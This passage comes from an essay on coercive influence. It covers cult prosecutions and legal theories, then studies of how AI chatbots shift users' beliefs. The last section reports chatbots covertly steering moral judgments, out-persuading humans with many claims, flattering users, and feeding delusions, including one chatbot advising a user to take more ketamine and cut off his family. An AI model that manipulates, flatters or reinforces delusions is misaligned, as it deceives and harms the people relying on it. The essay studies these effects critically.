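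The Japanese government also asked a court to dissolve the Unification Church as a religious corporation. Japanese courts had dissolved two other religious bodies, including Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, but in both cases leaders had committed crimes. This case rested on civil wrongs, mainly how the church had obtained donations. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court held that civil wrongs could be grounds for dissolution, and later that month the Tokyo District Court ordered it. The district court found that the church had harmed more than 1,500 people, who had lost about 20 billion yen. The church appealed. A dissolution order takes away a religious body's legal status and tax advantages, and a liquidator disposes of its assets, but believers may still meet and worship.

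### Forced labour in the United States

American prosecutors have no law on psychological subjection, but they have used a forced labour law against some of the same conduct. *United States v. Kozminski* (1988) concerned two men with intellectual disabilities who worked without pay on a Michigan dairy farm. The US Supreme Court held that involuntary servitude required physical or legal coercion. Congress thought this too narrow, and in 2000 made it a crime to obtain someone's labour through threats of serious harm, or through a scheme meant to make the person believe that serious harm would follow if they stopped working.

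Since 2008, serious harm under the statute can be psychological, financial or reputational, as long as it is bad enough to make a reasonable person with the victim's background, in the victim's circumstances, keep working to avoid it. This standard covers pressure that falls between a mugger's threats and a beggar's pleas, which the judge in *Fishman* left out when he compared the two. Jurors decide what the victim had reason to fear and whether the defendant meant her to fear it. They don't have to decide whether she had free will.

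The prosecution of Keith Raniere fitted this law unusually well. He led NXIVM, a company near Albany, New York, that sold self-improvement courses, and he secretly controlled a group of women inside it. Recruits had to hand over "collateral", such as nude photographs or letters accusing relatives of crimes, which they feared the group would release if they left or disobeyed. They then did unpaid work, and some had to have sex with Raniere. Zablocki had trouble measuring exit costs, but in this case prosecutors could show the jury the collateral that made women afraid to leave. Jurors convicted Raniere in 2019 of crimes including sex trafficking and forced labour conspiracy. A judge sentenced him to 120 years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the trafficking convictions in 2022.

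Lawrence Ray used confession much as Lifton had described. He persuaded the students that they had poisoned him or damaged his property, recorded their admissions, and demanded that they pay him back. Some did heavy work on his relative's land in North Carolina, and one gave him the money she earned from prostitution. Ray also used violence. In 2022 a jury convicted him of offences that included extortion, sex trafficking and forced labour. His helper, Isabella Pollok, went to prison for money laundering.

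The psychologist Dawn Hughes testified for the prosecution at both trials, explaining how abusers can control people and why victims may stay or delay reporting. Such general testimony helps jurors understand behaviour that might otherwise look like consent. The expert does not have to say that a technique overpowered a particular person's will, the claim that kept Singer's theory out of *Fishman*.

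The case against OneTaste, a company that sold courses in "orgasmic meditation", had less physical evidence of coercion. Prosecutors said its founder, Nicole Daedone, and its former head of sales, Rachel Cherwitz, had used debt, surveillance and emotional pressure to make members work and perform sexual acts for little or no pay. The defence said the members were adults who had chosen an unusual life, could leave at any time, and later regretted their choice. In June 2025 a Brooklyn jury convicted both women of forced labour conspiracy. Because the charge was conspiracy, prosecutors had to prove that the women had agreed to obtain forced labour, but not that any particular member's labour was forced.

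The same statute has not helped people whose main fear was losing their religious community. Marc and Claire Headley, who worked for years in Scientology's Sea Organization, sued under it and lost on appeal in 2012. The judges found that the couple had many chances to leave, and that a church may warn members that it will cut them off if they leave.

### Can a court judge the method and not the belief?

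Critics of the French laws argue that words such as "subjection" let the state punish beliefs it dislikes. A prosecutor who finds a doctrine absurd may conclude that only a damaged mind could accept it. CESNUR has campaigned against these laws for years, and bodies with no stake in the dispute over brainwashing support its objection. In 2002 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked France to reconsider the 2001 law. France also has a government agency that monitors "sectarian deviations", so officials may suspect a group before anyone has complained of a crime.

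Supporters reply that the laws punish methods and harm, whatever the group believes. This reply is stronger when the law names specific acts. A court can find out whether a fundraiser told a widow to mortgage her house, or whether a leader kept compromising photographs, without knowing anything about the group's theology. The phrase "techniques likely to alter judgment" is much vaguer, since fasting, chanting and a persuasive sermon could all qualify. A French judge identifying such techniques faces much the same scientific disagreement as the judge in *Fishman*. The requirement of serious harm keeps most ordinary religious practice out of court, but it doesn't help the judge decide whether the technique or the believer's own conviction led to the harm.

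Japan's ban on exploiting spiritual fear also comes close to regulating doctrine, because a fundraiser who says that a dead ancestor will suffer until the family pays may sincerely believe it. The law can still let a priest teach that ancestors suffer while forbidding him to use the teaching to extract a donation. Under *Molko*, an American court would probably also protect the teaching, and would ask whether the church obtained the gift through a lie or an abuse of trust.

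## What separates coercive influence on an adult's goals from ordinary influence?

Courts can rule on deception or physical confinement without defining coercive influence in general. Some critics doubt that a general definition is possible. In March 1976, during Patty Hearst's trial, the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz wrote in *The New Republic* that people use the word "brainwashing" only for psychological "influences of which we disapprove".

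The sociologist Thomas Robbins made a similar objection in *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law* (1980–81). He argued that "brainwashing" and "mind control" are residual labels for whatever still disturbs people about a group after they have dealt with fraud, threats and false imprisonment under their own names. In *Katz*, a psychologist who testified for the parents admitted that the traits she saw in Unification Church members fitted no heading in the standard diagnostic manual. Two sociologists compiled ten supposed marks of a "Moonie", including a fixed smile, a glassy stare and cheap, ill-fitting clothes. Robbins also complained that the label combines claims a court can check, such as that a recruiter lied, with claims nobody knows how to check, such as that rituals destroy free will.

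Szasz was right that the word "brainwashing" expresses disapproval. So does "murder", yet people can still say what separates murder from self-defence. Answering the sceptics requires a similar way to separate coercive influence from ordinary influence, using a standard that produces the same result whether or not the observer likes the group.

### The continuum in *Fishman*

In *Fishman*, Jensen described a continuum from extreme physical coercion to completely independent decisions. He put cults, fraternities, armies and self-help groups in between, but did not say in what order.

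Few real decisions are fully independent. *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia article sympathetic to Singer and Ofshe, suggests that people feel independent largely because the pressures on them conflict. A student whose parents favour law, whose friends favour music and whose teacher favours chemistry has some room to decide. She would have much less if one person had arranged for everyone around her to favour the same thing.

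A single scale from ordinary to coercive influence also hides important differences. An army tells recruits what it is but may prosecute them for leaving, whereas the recruiters who met David Molko at the bus stop hid their identity but told him he was free to go. It isn't obvious which is more coercive.

Steven Hassan and his co-authors, who want courts to hear more of these cases, also use a continuum in Psychiatric Times, with informed consent at the ethical end. One objection is that nobody can say where acceptable influence stops. They reply that a slippery slope is still a slope, and that juries apply "reasonable doubt" without an exact definition. This is a fair answer about borderline cases, but they summarise the general idea as "You just can't treat people that way and get away with it", which is the kind of disapproval Szasz had in mind.

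### Judging by beliefs or by change

Holding a false or absurd belief does not by itself show that a person was coerced. A father who says his daughter must have been brainwashed, because nobody in her right mind would follow Moon, has assumed what he needs to show. David Richards, who chaired a New York University law school panel published as *Effects of Cult Membership and Activities* (1980–81), reminded the audience that Thomas Hobbes and many other English people had thought the radical Puritan sects insane. Those sects helped to establish the religious liberty that Americans now take for granted.

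What a person is led to say or believe is a poor guide to the method used, as police interrogation shows. American detectives may falsely tell a suspect that they have found his fingerprints. *Extreme Influence* reports that such tactics lead guilty people to confess and occasionally persuade an innocent person that he committed the crime and has forgotten it. The detectives treat both suspects the same way, even though the guilty one admits something true and the innocent one comes to believe something false.

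Some beliefs are dangerous enough to justify intervention. The law professor Richard Delgado told the panel that nobody would allow a religion to practise human sacrifice, even if the victims seemed willing. But a state can forbid killing without deciding how the victims became willing.

Another approach is to judge influence by how drastically it changes a person. Everyone interferes with other people's personalities to some extent, as Agassi (1990) observes in *Brainwashing*, but "brainwashing" refers to something much more drastic than friends influencing one another's tastes. Observers may agree more easily on whether someone has changed drastically than on whether his beliefs are absurd. However, this test would also treat as victims an atheist who becomes a priest after years of thought and an alcoholic who stops drinking and builds his life around a fellowship of former drinkers.

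It would also clear most of the Chinese jailers of coercion, because they made almost no lasting converts among the Westerners Lifton studied. *Extreme Influence* describes thought reform as effective mainly at training people to act and speak as the organisation wants while they remain in it. Dr. Vincent's captors coerced him whether or not he later recovered his old opinions.

A more careful outcome test would be whether beliefs fade when the pressure stops, as those of most released prisoners did. But enthusiasm from a religious retreat often fades too, and observers can apply the test only to people who have already left.

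A process test depends instead on how the influence worked and whether the person had a real chance to refuse it. It can answer Szasz only if its users accept the results they dislike. Deprogramming is a good check because many critics of cults defended it, even though deprogrammers often locked people in. In *Religious Totalism as Slavery*, Delgado (1980–81) acknowledges that opponents of deprogramming could use his own argument against the practice.

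### Delgado on knowledge and capacity

The law generally treats a decision as voluntary when a person knows what he is deciding and is capable of judging it. Delgado argues that recruits to certain cults never have the knowledge and the capacity at the same time.

On the first evening, a recruit can think clearly, but he believes he is having dinner with a group of friends. Over the next weeks or months, he sleeps and eats badly, chants, sees few outsiders and learns to feel guilty. When the group finally tells him what it is and what it will demand, he can no longer judge clearly. No one has physically forced him to join, and he may eventually know all the facts, but he has never made an informed decision because he didn't have those facts while he could still think clearly.

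The claim about knowledge has good support in some cases, including those of Molko and Tracy Leal. Robbins told the panel that West Coast recruiters for the Unification Church had called themselves the Creative Community Project, and that he had seen very deceptive workshops at Yale. But at a workshop he attended in 1974, he knew immediately that the meeting was religious, and he thought it very difficult to meet the Hare Krishnas without noticing that they were religious. Some recruiters therefore conceal who they are, but this cannot be assumed of every group that people call a cult.

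The claim about capacity is weaker. Most of Barker's guests declined to join after a weekend in a tightly controlled setting. The psychiatrist Thomas Gutheil, one of Hassan's co-authors in Psychiatric Times, examined a young man in Moon's organisation to assess whether he was competent to give it money. The man explained his decision fluently and had trouble only with a proverb-interpretation test. Gutheil thought the gift unwise but could not show that the man was incompetent. Even *Extreme Influence*, which takes a position close to Delgado's, finds no evidence that thought reform destroys a person's capacity to resist.

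Robbins also objected to Delgado's use of "capacity" because the word implies mental incompetence, which courts may not declare without hearings and other safeguards. Dick Anthony replied in *The Fact Pattern behind the Deprogramming Controversy* that Delgado relied on a small minority of scholars to separate groups that brainwash from groups that do not. Delgado later wrote an explicit defence of deprogramming, *When Religious Exercise Is Not Free* (1984).

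His argument does not need the claim about damaged judgment. When Leal learned the truth, she had lived with the group for three weeks, and leaving meant giving up new friends and a cause she had begun to care about. She would have given up almost nothing by leaving on the first day, but she did not yet know the truth about the group. This version keeps Delgado's point about timing, and an observer can check it by finding out when the group disclosed the facts and what the recruit would have had to give up to refuse at that moment.

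The timing also explains two of the remedies Delgado lists. Compulsory disclosure gives a recruit the knowledge while he can still leave easily. A cooling-off period gives him time at home, rested and informed, before he commits himself. Neither requires a judge to decide whether his new faith is sincere or sensible, unlike conservatorships, which Delgado also lists.

### Ten warning signs

A process test needs warning signs, which are observable features of a setting that raise suspicion about how a person came by his goals but do not prove coercion. The ten signs below combine features from the prison studies, the theories of Lifton, Zablocki and Delgado, and the court cases. No researcher has proposed or tested them as a set. The questions concern the setting, so an observer can begin to answer them without interpreting anyone's demeanor.

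| Warning sign | Question for an observer | Strength of the evidence | Harmless setting that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of information | Can members read critics and talk privately to outsiders without punishment? | Good that it helps to maintain beliefs; no study isolates its effect | A jury kept away from news during a trial |
| Isolation from alternatives | Does the member still see people who would take him in? | Fair: Galanter's joiners had weaker outside ties than late dropouts, but the groups were small | An Antarctic research station |
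| Concealment at entry | Did the newcomer know who was inviting him and what members have to do? | Good for some recruiters; poor on how common it is | A psychology experiment that reveals its purpose afterwards |
| Commitment by undisclosed steps | If he had asked at the first step where it led, would he have got a true answer? | Fair: detailed histories such as Amy's, without comparison groups | A treasure hunt |
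| Disclosure of secrets in one direction | Do the people in charge learn his secrets without revealing theirs, and can they use them against him? | Good in particular cases, including Vincent's prison and NXIVM | Psychotherapy |
| Doctrine no experience can correct | Can the leaders name anything that would show they were wrong? | Weak: interviews, and much depends on the observer's judgment | Many ordinary churches |
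| Language that ends doubt | When a member raises a doubt, does he get a reason or a label? | Weak: mainly Lifton's interviews | A sports team with a slogan for every setback |
| Rising exit costs | What would he lose by leaving now that he would not have lost a year ago? | Fair: many case histories, but Zablocki reported no measurements | A job with a pension |
| Goals that follow the leader's changes | When the leader reversed himself without giving a reason, who followed? | Weak: Zablocki proposed a test but gave no results | Staff who change projects when their manager does |
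| Benefit to the influencer | Who gains from the member's money, work or sexual availability? | Good that it occurs; weak as proof of coercion | A paid fitness coach |

No single sign is enough to identify coercion, because the same sign can appear in harmless settings. A therapist hears a client's secrets and reveals few of her own, but she has a duty of confidentiality and the client can stop going. In the groups that Psychiatric Times describes, leaders threaten to disclose what a member has confessed if he seems likely to leave. The danger comes from the listener's ability to use what he hears, so an observer has to ask about that as well as whether the disclosure is one-sided.

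Gradual commitment is equally common. A piano teacher does not explain ten years of lessons on the first day, and may not have planned them, but she will tell a pupil who asks what the advanced lessons involve. A recruiter who plans to ask for a man's savings in the third month but denies it in the first is relying on his ignorance.

*Extreme Influence* gives an example of information control in a large therapy organisation whose leaders assaulted and exploited its clients. At a meeting of several hundred members, people for once spoke openly about their treatment. When they discovered how many others shared their doubts, they rebelled, and the organisation collapsed. Many members evidently had doubts before the meeting but had not known that others did too. This is only one case, however, and these people had a great deal to rebel against.

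### A monastery, an army and a commune

Catholic monasteries, army basic training and Synanon, a California commune that Charles Dederich founded as a drug treatment programme in 1958, all isolate people and try to change how they live. The marks below are rough judgments of a typical monastery, a volunteer army and Synanon in the late 1970s, and another observer could reasonably change several of them.

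| Warning sign | Monastery | Basic training | Synanon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation from alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concealment at entry | No | No | Partly |
| Commitment by undisclosed steps | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure of secrets in one direction | Partly | No | Partly |
| Doctrine no experience can correct | Yes | No | Yes |
| Language that ends doubt | Partly | Yes | Yes |
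| Rising exit costs | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Goals that follow the leader's changes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Benefit to the influencer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A man who wants to become a monk can read the rule of the order before he arrives. Catholic church law requires a novitiate of at least a year, during which he may leave freely, and then at least three years under temporary vows before he can take permanent ones. Vows made under force or grave fear are invalid. The law also generally bars the director of novices from hearing their confessions, so the person in charge of a novice's training usually does not learn his sins that way.

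These rules protect newcomers to a monastery unusually well, but leaving becomes harder later. A monk who goes home at fifty may have no savings and no recent experience of paid work. Church law gives him no right to payment for his years of labour, although it requires the order to treat him fairly and charitably. Some monasteries also break the rules, so an observer would have to find out what happens to novices who say they want to leave.

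Military basic training looks harsh, and its methods do resemble those of coercive groups. An essay published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation compared the US Marines' methods with those of Hearst's captors, and quoted a newspaper's description of eleven weeks of fear and stress "designed to break down civilian habits and instill instant obedience". But a Marine volunteer knows that he is joining the Marines, training ends on a known date, and he can go back to his family with his old religion and politics. *Extreme Influence* treats military academies as related to thought reform but far less extreme, because they attack a person's identity less and control less of his life.

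The army is hardest to defend on freedom to leave, because a volunteer who walks out can face prosecution, although some armies give new recruits a short period to change their minds. His informed consent at entry therefore matters more than a monk's. A conscript has given no such consent. American courts have rejected the claim that conscription is slavery, but it is still coercion, and its defenders have to justify it by the country's need for soldiers.

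Addicts came to Synanon for treatment. According to *Extreme Influence*, it failed to rehabilitate many of them for long, and Dederich eventually taught that addiction was incurable and that people who had agreed to a cure had to live in the community for the rest of their lives. In group sessions, members humiliated one another over their childhoods and sexual experiences. In the late 1970s Dederich also pressed men to have vasectomies and married couples to separate and take new partners, and many complied. In 1978 two members put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of a lawyer who had won a case against Synanon.

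Even so, Robbins told the panel that many people left Synanon voluntarily, despite occasional violence or threats against those who wanted to go. But the leader kept changing what membership required after people had given up their homes and jobs, and some had reason to fear what would happen if they refused.

### Why entry and exit count for more

Counting the marks would rank these three settings sensibly but fail in other cases. Delgado describes *United States v. Ingalls* (1947), in which a woman kept a servant in her house without pay, forbade her to have friends, and told her she would end up in prison or a mental institution if she left. The court held that this was involuntary servitude. The employer needed no sacred doctrine, confession or special language, so the house would show fewer of the marks than a well-run monastery. The case concerned labour, not belief, but if the employer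 had also tried to convert her servant, nobody could have trusted the conversion.

Informed entry matters because it lets a person judge the group by values he held before it began to influence him, as Barker's definition of choice also requires. A novice who knows about the silence, the obedience and the lack of newspapers before he enters can accept them as part of a life he wants. If a group reveals the same restrictions only after he has moved in, his agreement is much weaker evidence of what he wanted.

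But nobody can know in advance what ten years of obedience will be like. A member who can leave, even for a month, can hear critics, compare the group's predictions with what happens outside, and return if he still wants to. Freedom to leave also makes several of the other signs weaker evidence of coercion, because controlling information works poorly on someone who can read elsewhere. It does not fully make up for deceptive recruitment, however, since he may already have given away his savings.

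A rule that members may leave gives them a usable exit only if they know about it, have the means to travel and support themselves, and can go without being punished. A member who leaves will still lose something, as a monk who leaves his monastery loses daily life with his brothers. It is more suspicious when the group adds a loss to keep him in, for example by threatening to publish what he has confessed. Shunning is harder to classify, because it can be a punishment even though each person is free to choose his friends.

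In a survey by Galanter and colleagues that Robbins cites, 97% of Unification Church members said nobody had done more to discourage them from leaving than express some disapproval or argue a little. About 1% said members had restricted their movements, for less than an hour. This is good evidence against routine imprisonment. It is weaker evidence that leaving was easy, because the survey covered people who had stayed, and members who never try to leave don't find out what others would do to stop them.

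People on opposite sides of the dispute can agree that the freedom to leave matters. Marcia Rudin, who had co-written a book attacking cults, told the panel that she wanted a law guaranteeing members that freedom, not a law against joining any group. For the kind of member Janja Lalich describes, who hardly thinks of leaving, hearing from people who left and are doing well may matter more.

### People who choose to submit

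Some adults want a life in which somebody else makes the decisions. A nun who takes a vow of obedience may know exactly what she is giving up, and she might reasonably resent an observer who treats her obedience as a symptom. Critics of the brainwashing claim argue that people are not fully free unless they are free to surrender their freedom.

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1981) offers a way to respect such a choice. He holds that a person is autonomous when he reflects on the influences that move him and identifies with them, provided that he came to identify with them in an acceptable way. On this view, a nun who has thought about her wish to obey, and endorses it, can be autonomous in obeying. The proviso is necessary because a successfully manipulated group member also endorses his motives. It could reasonably require, among other things, that people know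 what they are joining and are realistically able to leave, since these conditions help to distinguish the nun from the manipulated member.

Delgado is less willing to defer to consent. He proposes treating the most extreme groups as a form of slavery under the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, partly to avoid the question of whether members joined voluntarily. A group could not defend itself by showing that a member believed in his own enslavement. He compares slavery with suicide as something too final for society to allow, and cites John Stuart Mill's argument that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free to give up his freedom.

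This argument would override the nun's choice if it were applied to every strict community. The older court decisions he cites support a narrower rule. They concerned peonage, the practice of forcing people to work off a debt. Judges held that peonage was illegal even if the worker had begun voluntarily, because the law forbade compelling him to continue. By the same reasoning, a person may promise lifelong obedience and keep that promise, but nobody may force her to keep it.

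Someone might want a commitment she cannot escape because she expects to be tempted to break it. People make such arrangements for limited purposes, as when a gambler asks a casino to refuse him entry. The gambler knows which temptation he is guarding against, and he remains free in the rest of his life. A person who gives a leader permanent control over her beliefs, friends and money cannot know what the leader will ask for later, or whether she will discover a good reason to refuse. Insisting that she be able to leave does deny her the binding commitment she may sincerely want, but she can still stay and obey if she wants to.

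## Can conversations with AI systems change an adult's beliefs and values?

Some people now regularly consult an AI system about what to believe, want and do. A system used this way, an *AI guide*, might shape an adult's goals even though the usual reasons for suspecting coercion are missing, since he has not joined a group and can end the conversation whenever he likes. To judge that possibility, we need to know how much conversations with AI systems change people. Researchers can study this more rigorously than anyone has studied cults, because they can randomly assign people to different chatbots.

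### Five minutes of moral argument

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong tried to change people's moral judgments without telling them. They gave 53 young adults eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. The chatbot discussed the act itself for four of the scenarios and a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs, for the other four.

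The researchers instructed the first chatbot to argue against whatever the participant had just said. After a rating above 5 for the act, it raised excuses such as pressure on the wrongdoer or harm that could be undone. After a rating below 5, it raised foreseeable harm, neglected duties and the number of people affected. After a rating of exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It mostly asked questions, and the researchers had told it not to reveal which way it was pushing. Forty-seven participants rated the scenarios again 14 to 16 days later.

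| What the chatbot argued for | People | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter judgment | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| A more lenient judgment | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Nothing (neutral topic) | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot almost always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift when people answer a second time. To check for this drift, Teng and colleagues looked separately at the neutral-topic scenarios that people had first rated high or low. Those ratings did not change significantly during the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. But over the next two weeks, the high ones fell without any argument from a chatbot, so some of the leniency that remained after two weeks may be ordinary drift. The researchers also say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but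 the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation.

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, so the researchers conclude that participants did not notice the manipulation. This evidence is indirect, since someone could notice a chatbot steering them and still like it.

People can also change how they rate a stranger's behaviour without changing their own goals. A student who has come to think worse of nepotism might still accept a job from her uncle. Even the participants' views on punishment, a closely related judgment, moved only slightly at first, and two weeks later there was no overall difference from the neutral conversations. A new rating also doesn't prove that a person's values have changed. Someone who hears that a judge's friendship with a defendant could harm other people may make a better judgment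 by applying the values he already had to a point he had missed.

The chatbot argued a side based only on the rating a student had entered, which is more worrying than the size of the shift. Two students who rated the same act 3 and 7 would hear opposite arguments, each from a partner that seemed neutral, and neither could have known that their own rating determined which one they heard.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

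A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

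| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves. The researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and the best could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them, but their results did not improve significantly. No individual human did better than the AI average.

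The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The researchers found no secret technique, just as Lifton and Schein found none in the prison studies. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were very poor at telling when their partner's claims were false.

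In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. People gave about 21 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

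These results are strong evidence that an AI system can be more persuasive than experts in written conversations, but they don't show that it can coerce anyone. Participants could end the conversation after the second exchange and lost nothing by disagreeing, so this was not coercive persuasion in Schein's sense. The experiments also involved paid volunteers, strangers and very small sums of money, and the AI's advantage might be smaller against a friend or a doctor than against a canvasser.

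### The adviser who agrees

In both projects, researchers told the chatbot what to argue for. Ordinary chatbots have a different bias, called *sycophancy*. They tend to tell users what they want to hear, partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 AI models. One test used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. In the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

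They also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right and half a point lower for willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these results.

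This is closer to people's lives than a rating of an imaginary manager, although it measures what they intended to do, not whether they apologised. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the critical one may have caused part of the gap by persuading people they had been wrong. The preference for the flattering chatbot is the more troubling result, because it gives developers a commercial reason to keep chatbots sycophantic.

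### How a careful reasoner can come to believe something false

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) describe his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* and report that a support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 like it. To test whether this *delusional spiralling* requires poor reasoning, the researchers built a mathematical model of a rational user.

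Each round of the model's conversation has four steps. First, the user gives her opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vaccine is dangerous. The more strongly she believes an answer, the more likely she is to give it. Second, the chatbot obtains two relevant facts. Third, it chooses what to report. An impartial chatbot picks one of the facts at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever will most strengthen the opinion she gave. Fourth, she revises her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot is impartial.

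Suppose the vaccine is in fact safe. With the probabilities used in the simulations, 60% of the facts about a safe vaccine are reassuring and 40% are alarming, and for a dangerous vaccine it is the other way round. An alarming fact is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so each one she hears should multiply her odds of danger by 1.5. If she starts undecided, voices a doubt and keeps hearing alarming facts, her belief changes like this:

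| Alarming facts in a row | Odds that the vaccine is dangerous | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

A chatbot that is forbidden to say anything false can still mislead a user by choosing which of its two facts to report. If she voices a doubt about a vaccine and the chatbot reports an alarming fact whenever it has one, she will hear an alarming fact 64% of the time even if the vaccine is safe, because that is how often at least one of the two facts is alarming (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). She would expect an impartial chatbot to report an alarming fact 40% of the time if the vaccine were safe and 60% if it were dangerous, so the true facts she hears will look like evidence of danger.

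The rule against falsehood still helps. When she says she thinks the vaccine is safe, the same chatbot finds a reassuring fact 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), which is more often than it finds an alarming one when she voices doubts. With these numbers, she moves towards the truth on average as long as she is less than about 71% sure the vaccine is dangerous. Above that level, she voices her doubts so often that the chatbot's choices move her away from the truth on average. Three alarming facts at the start are enough to put her above that level.

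Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that was always sycophantic and free to invent facts. A truthful chatbot misled fewer users, but the number still rose as it became more sycophantic.

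They also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and tries to work out how much. She went wrong much less often than an unsuspecting user, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. If most of the replies were flattery, she could detect it and stop relying on them, but moderate flattery was harder to recognise. The chatbot that selected true facts misled her more often than the one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

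The model shows that spiralling is possible without bad reasoning, but not how often it happens or whether it explains what happened to Torres. The user in the model never asks a friend or reads a newspaper, so the chatbot is her only source on the subject. In the Chinese prisons, guards and cellmates had to enforce a similar isolation from other sources.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested the same mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them while a chatbot supplied more examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. If someone guessed "increases by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might supply 8, 10, 12, which fits both that rule and the real one.

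Of the people who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those who used the confirming chatbot and 5.9% of those who used a standard version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which examples to choose. Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale in the random group but rose by about 10 with the confirming chatbot and 5 with the standard one. More people in the random group failed to give a final confidence rating, but the gap is too large for the missing ratings to explain. People have little attachment to a guess about three numbers, so political or religious beliefs may not change in the same way.

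### Nineteen people and 390,000 messages

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of feedback in 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using them. Many of these people held grand pseudoscientific theories or believed that the chatbot was conscious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversations in more detail.

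An AI model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. About 15% of the people's messages endorsed one, as did 29% of the chatbots'. The researchers then estimated how much a delusional message from either side raised the odds of another, and how quickly this influence faded. They measured its half-life in turns, counting each message by whoever was being influenced as one turn.

| Influence | Immediate strength | Half-life (turns) | Average built-up influence |
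|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on himself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

People had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot. Its influence on them was weaker and lasted longer, though half of it was gone in less than one turn. It could still build up if the next delusional message arrived before the effect of the last one had worn off. The chatbot's influence on itself built up the most. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue, so sycophancy towards the user is only part of the explanation.

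The analysis fitted the messages clearly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the person. This is evidence that the chatbots did more than echo their users, but it shows only that their messages helped to predict what people wrote next. A developing illness, for example, could affect what a person wrote over several days and draw matching replies from the chatbot, without the replies making the person worse. Human raters who checked a sample also disagreed with about a third of the labels that marked people's messages as delusional.

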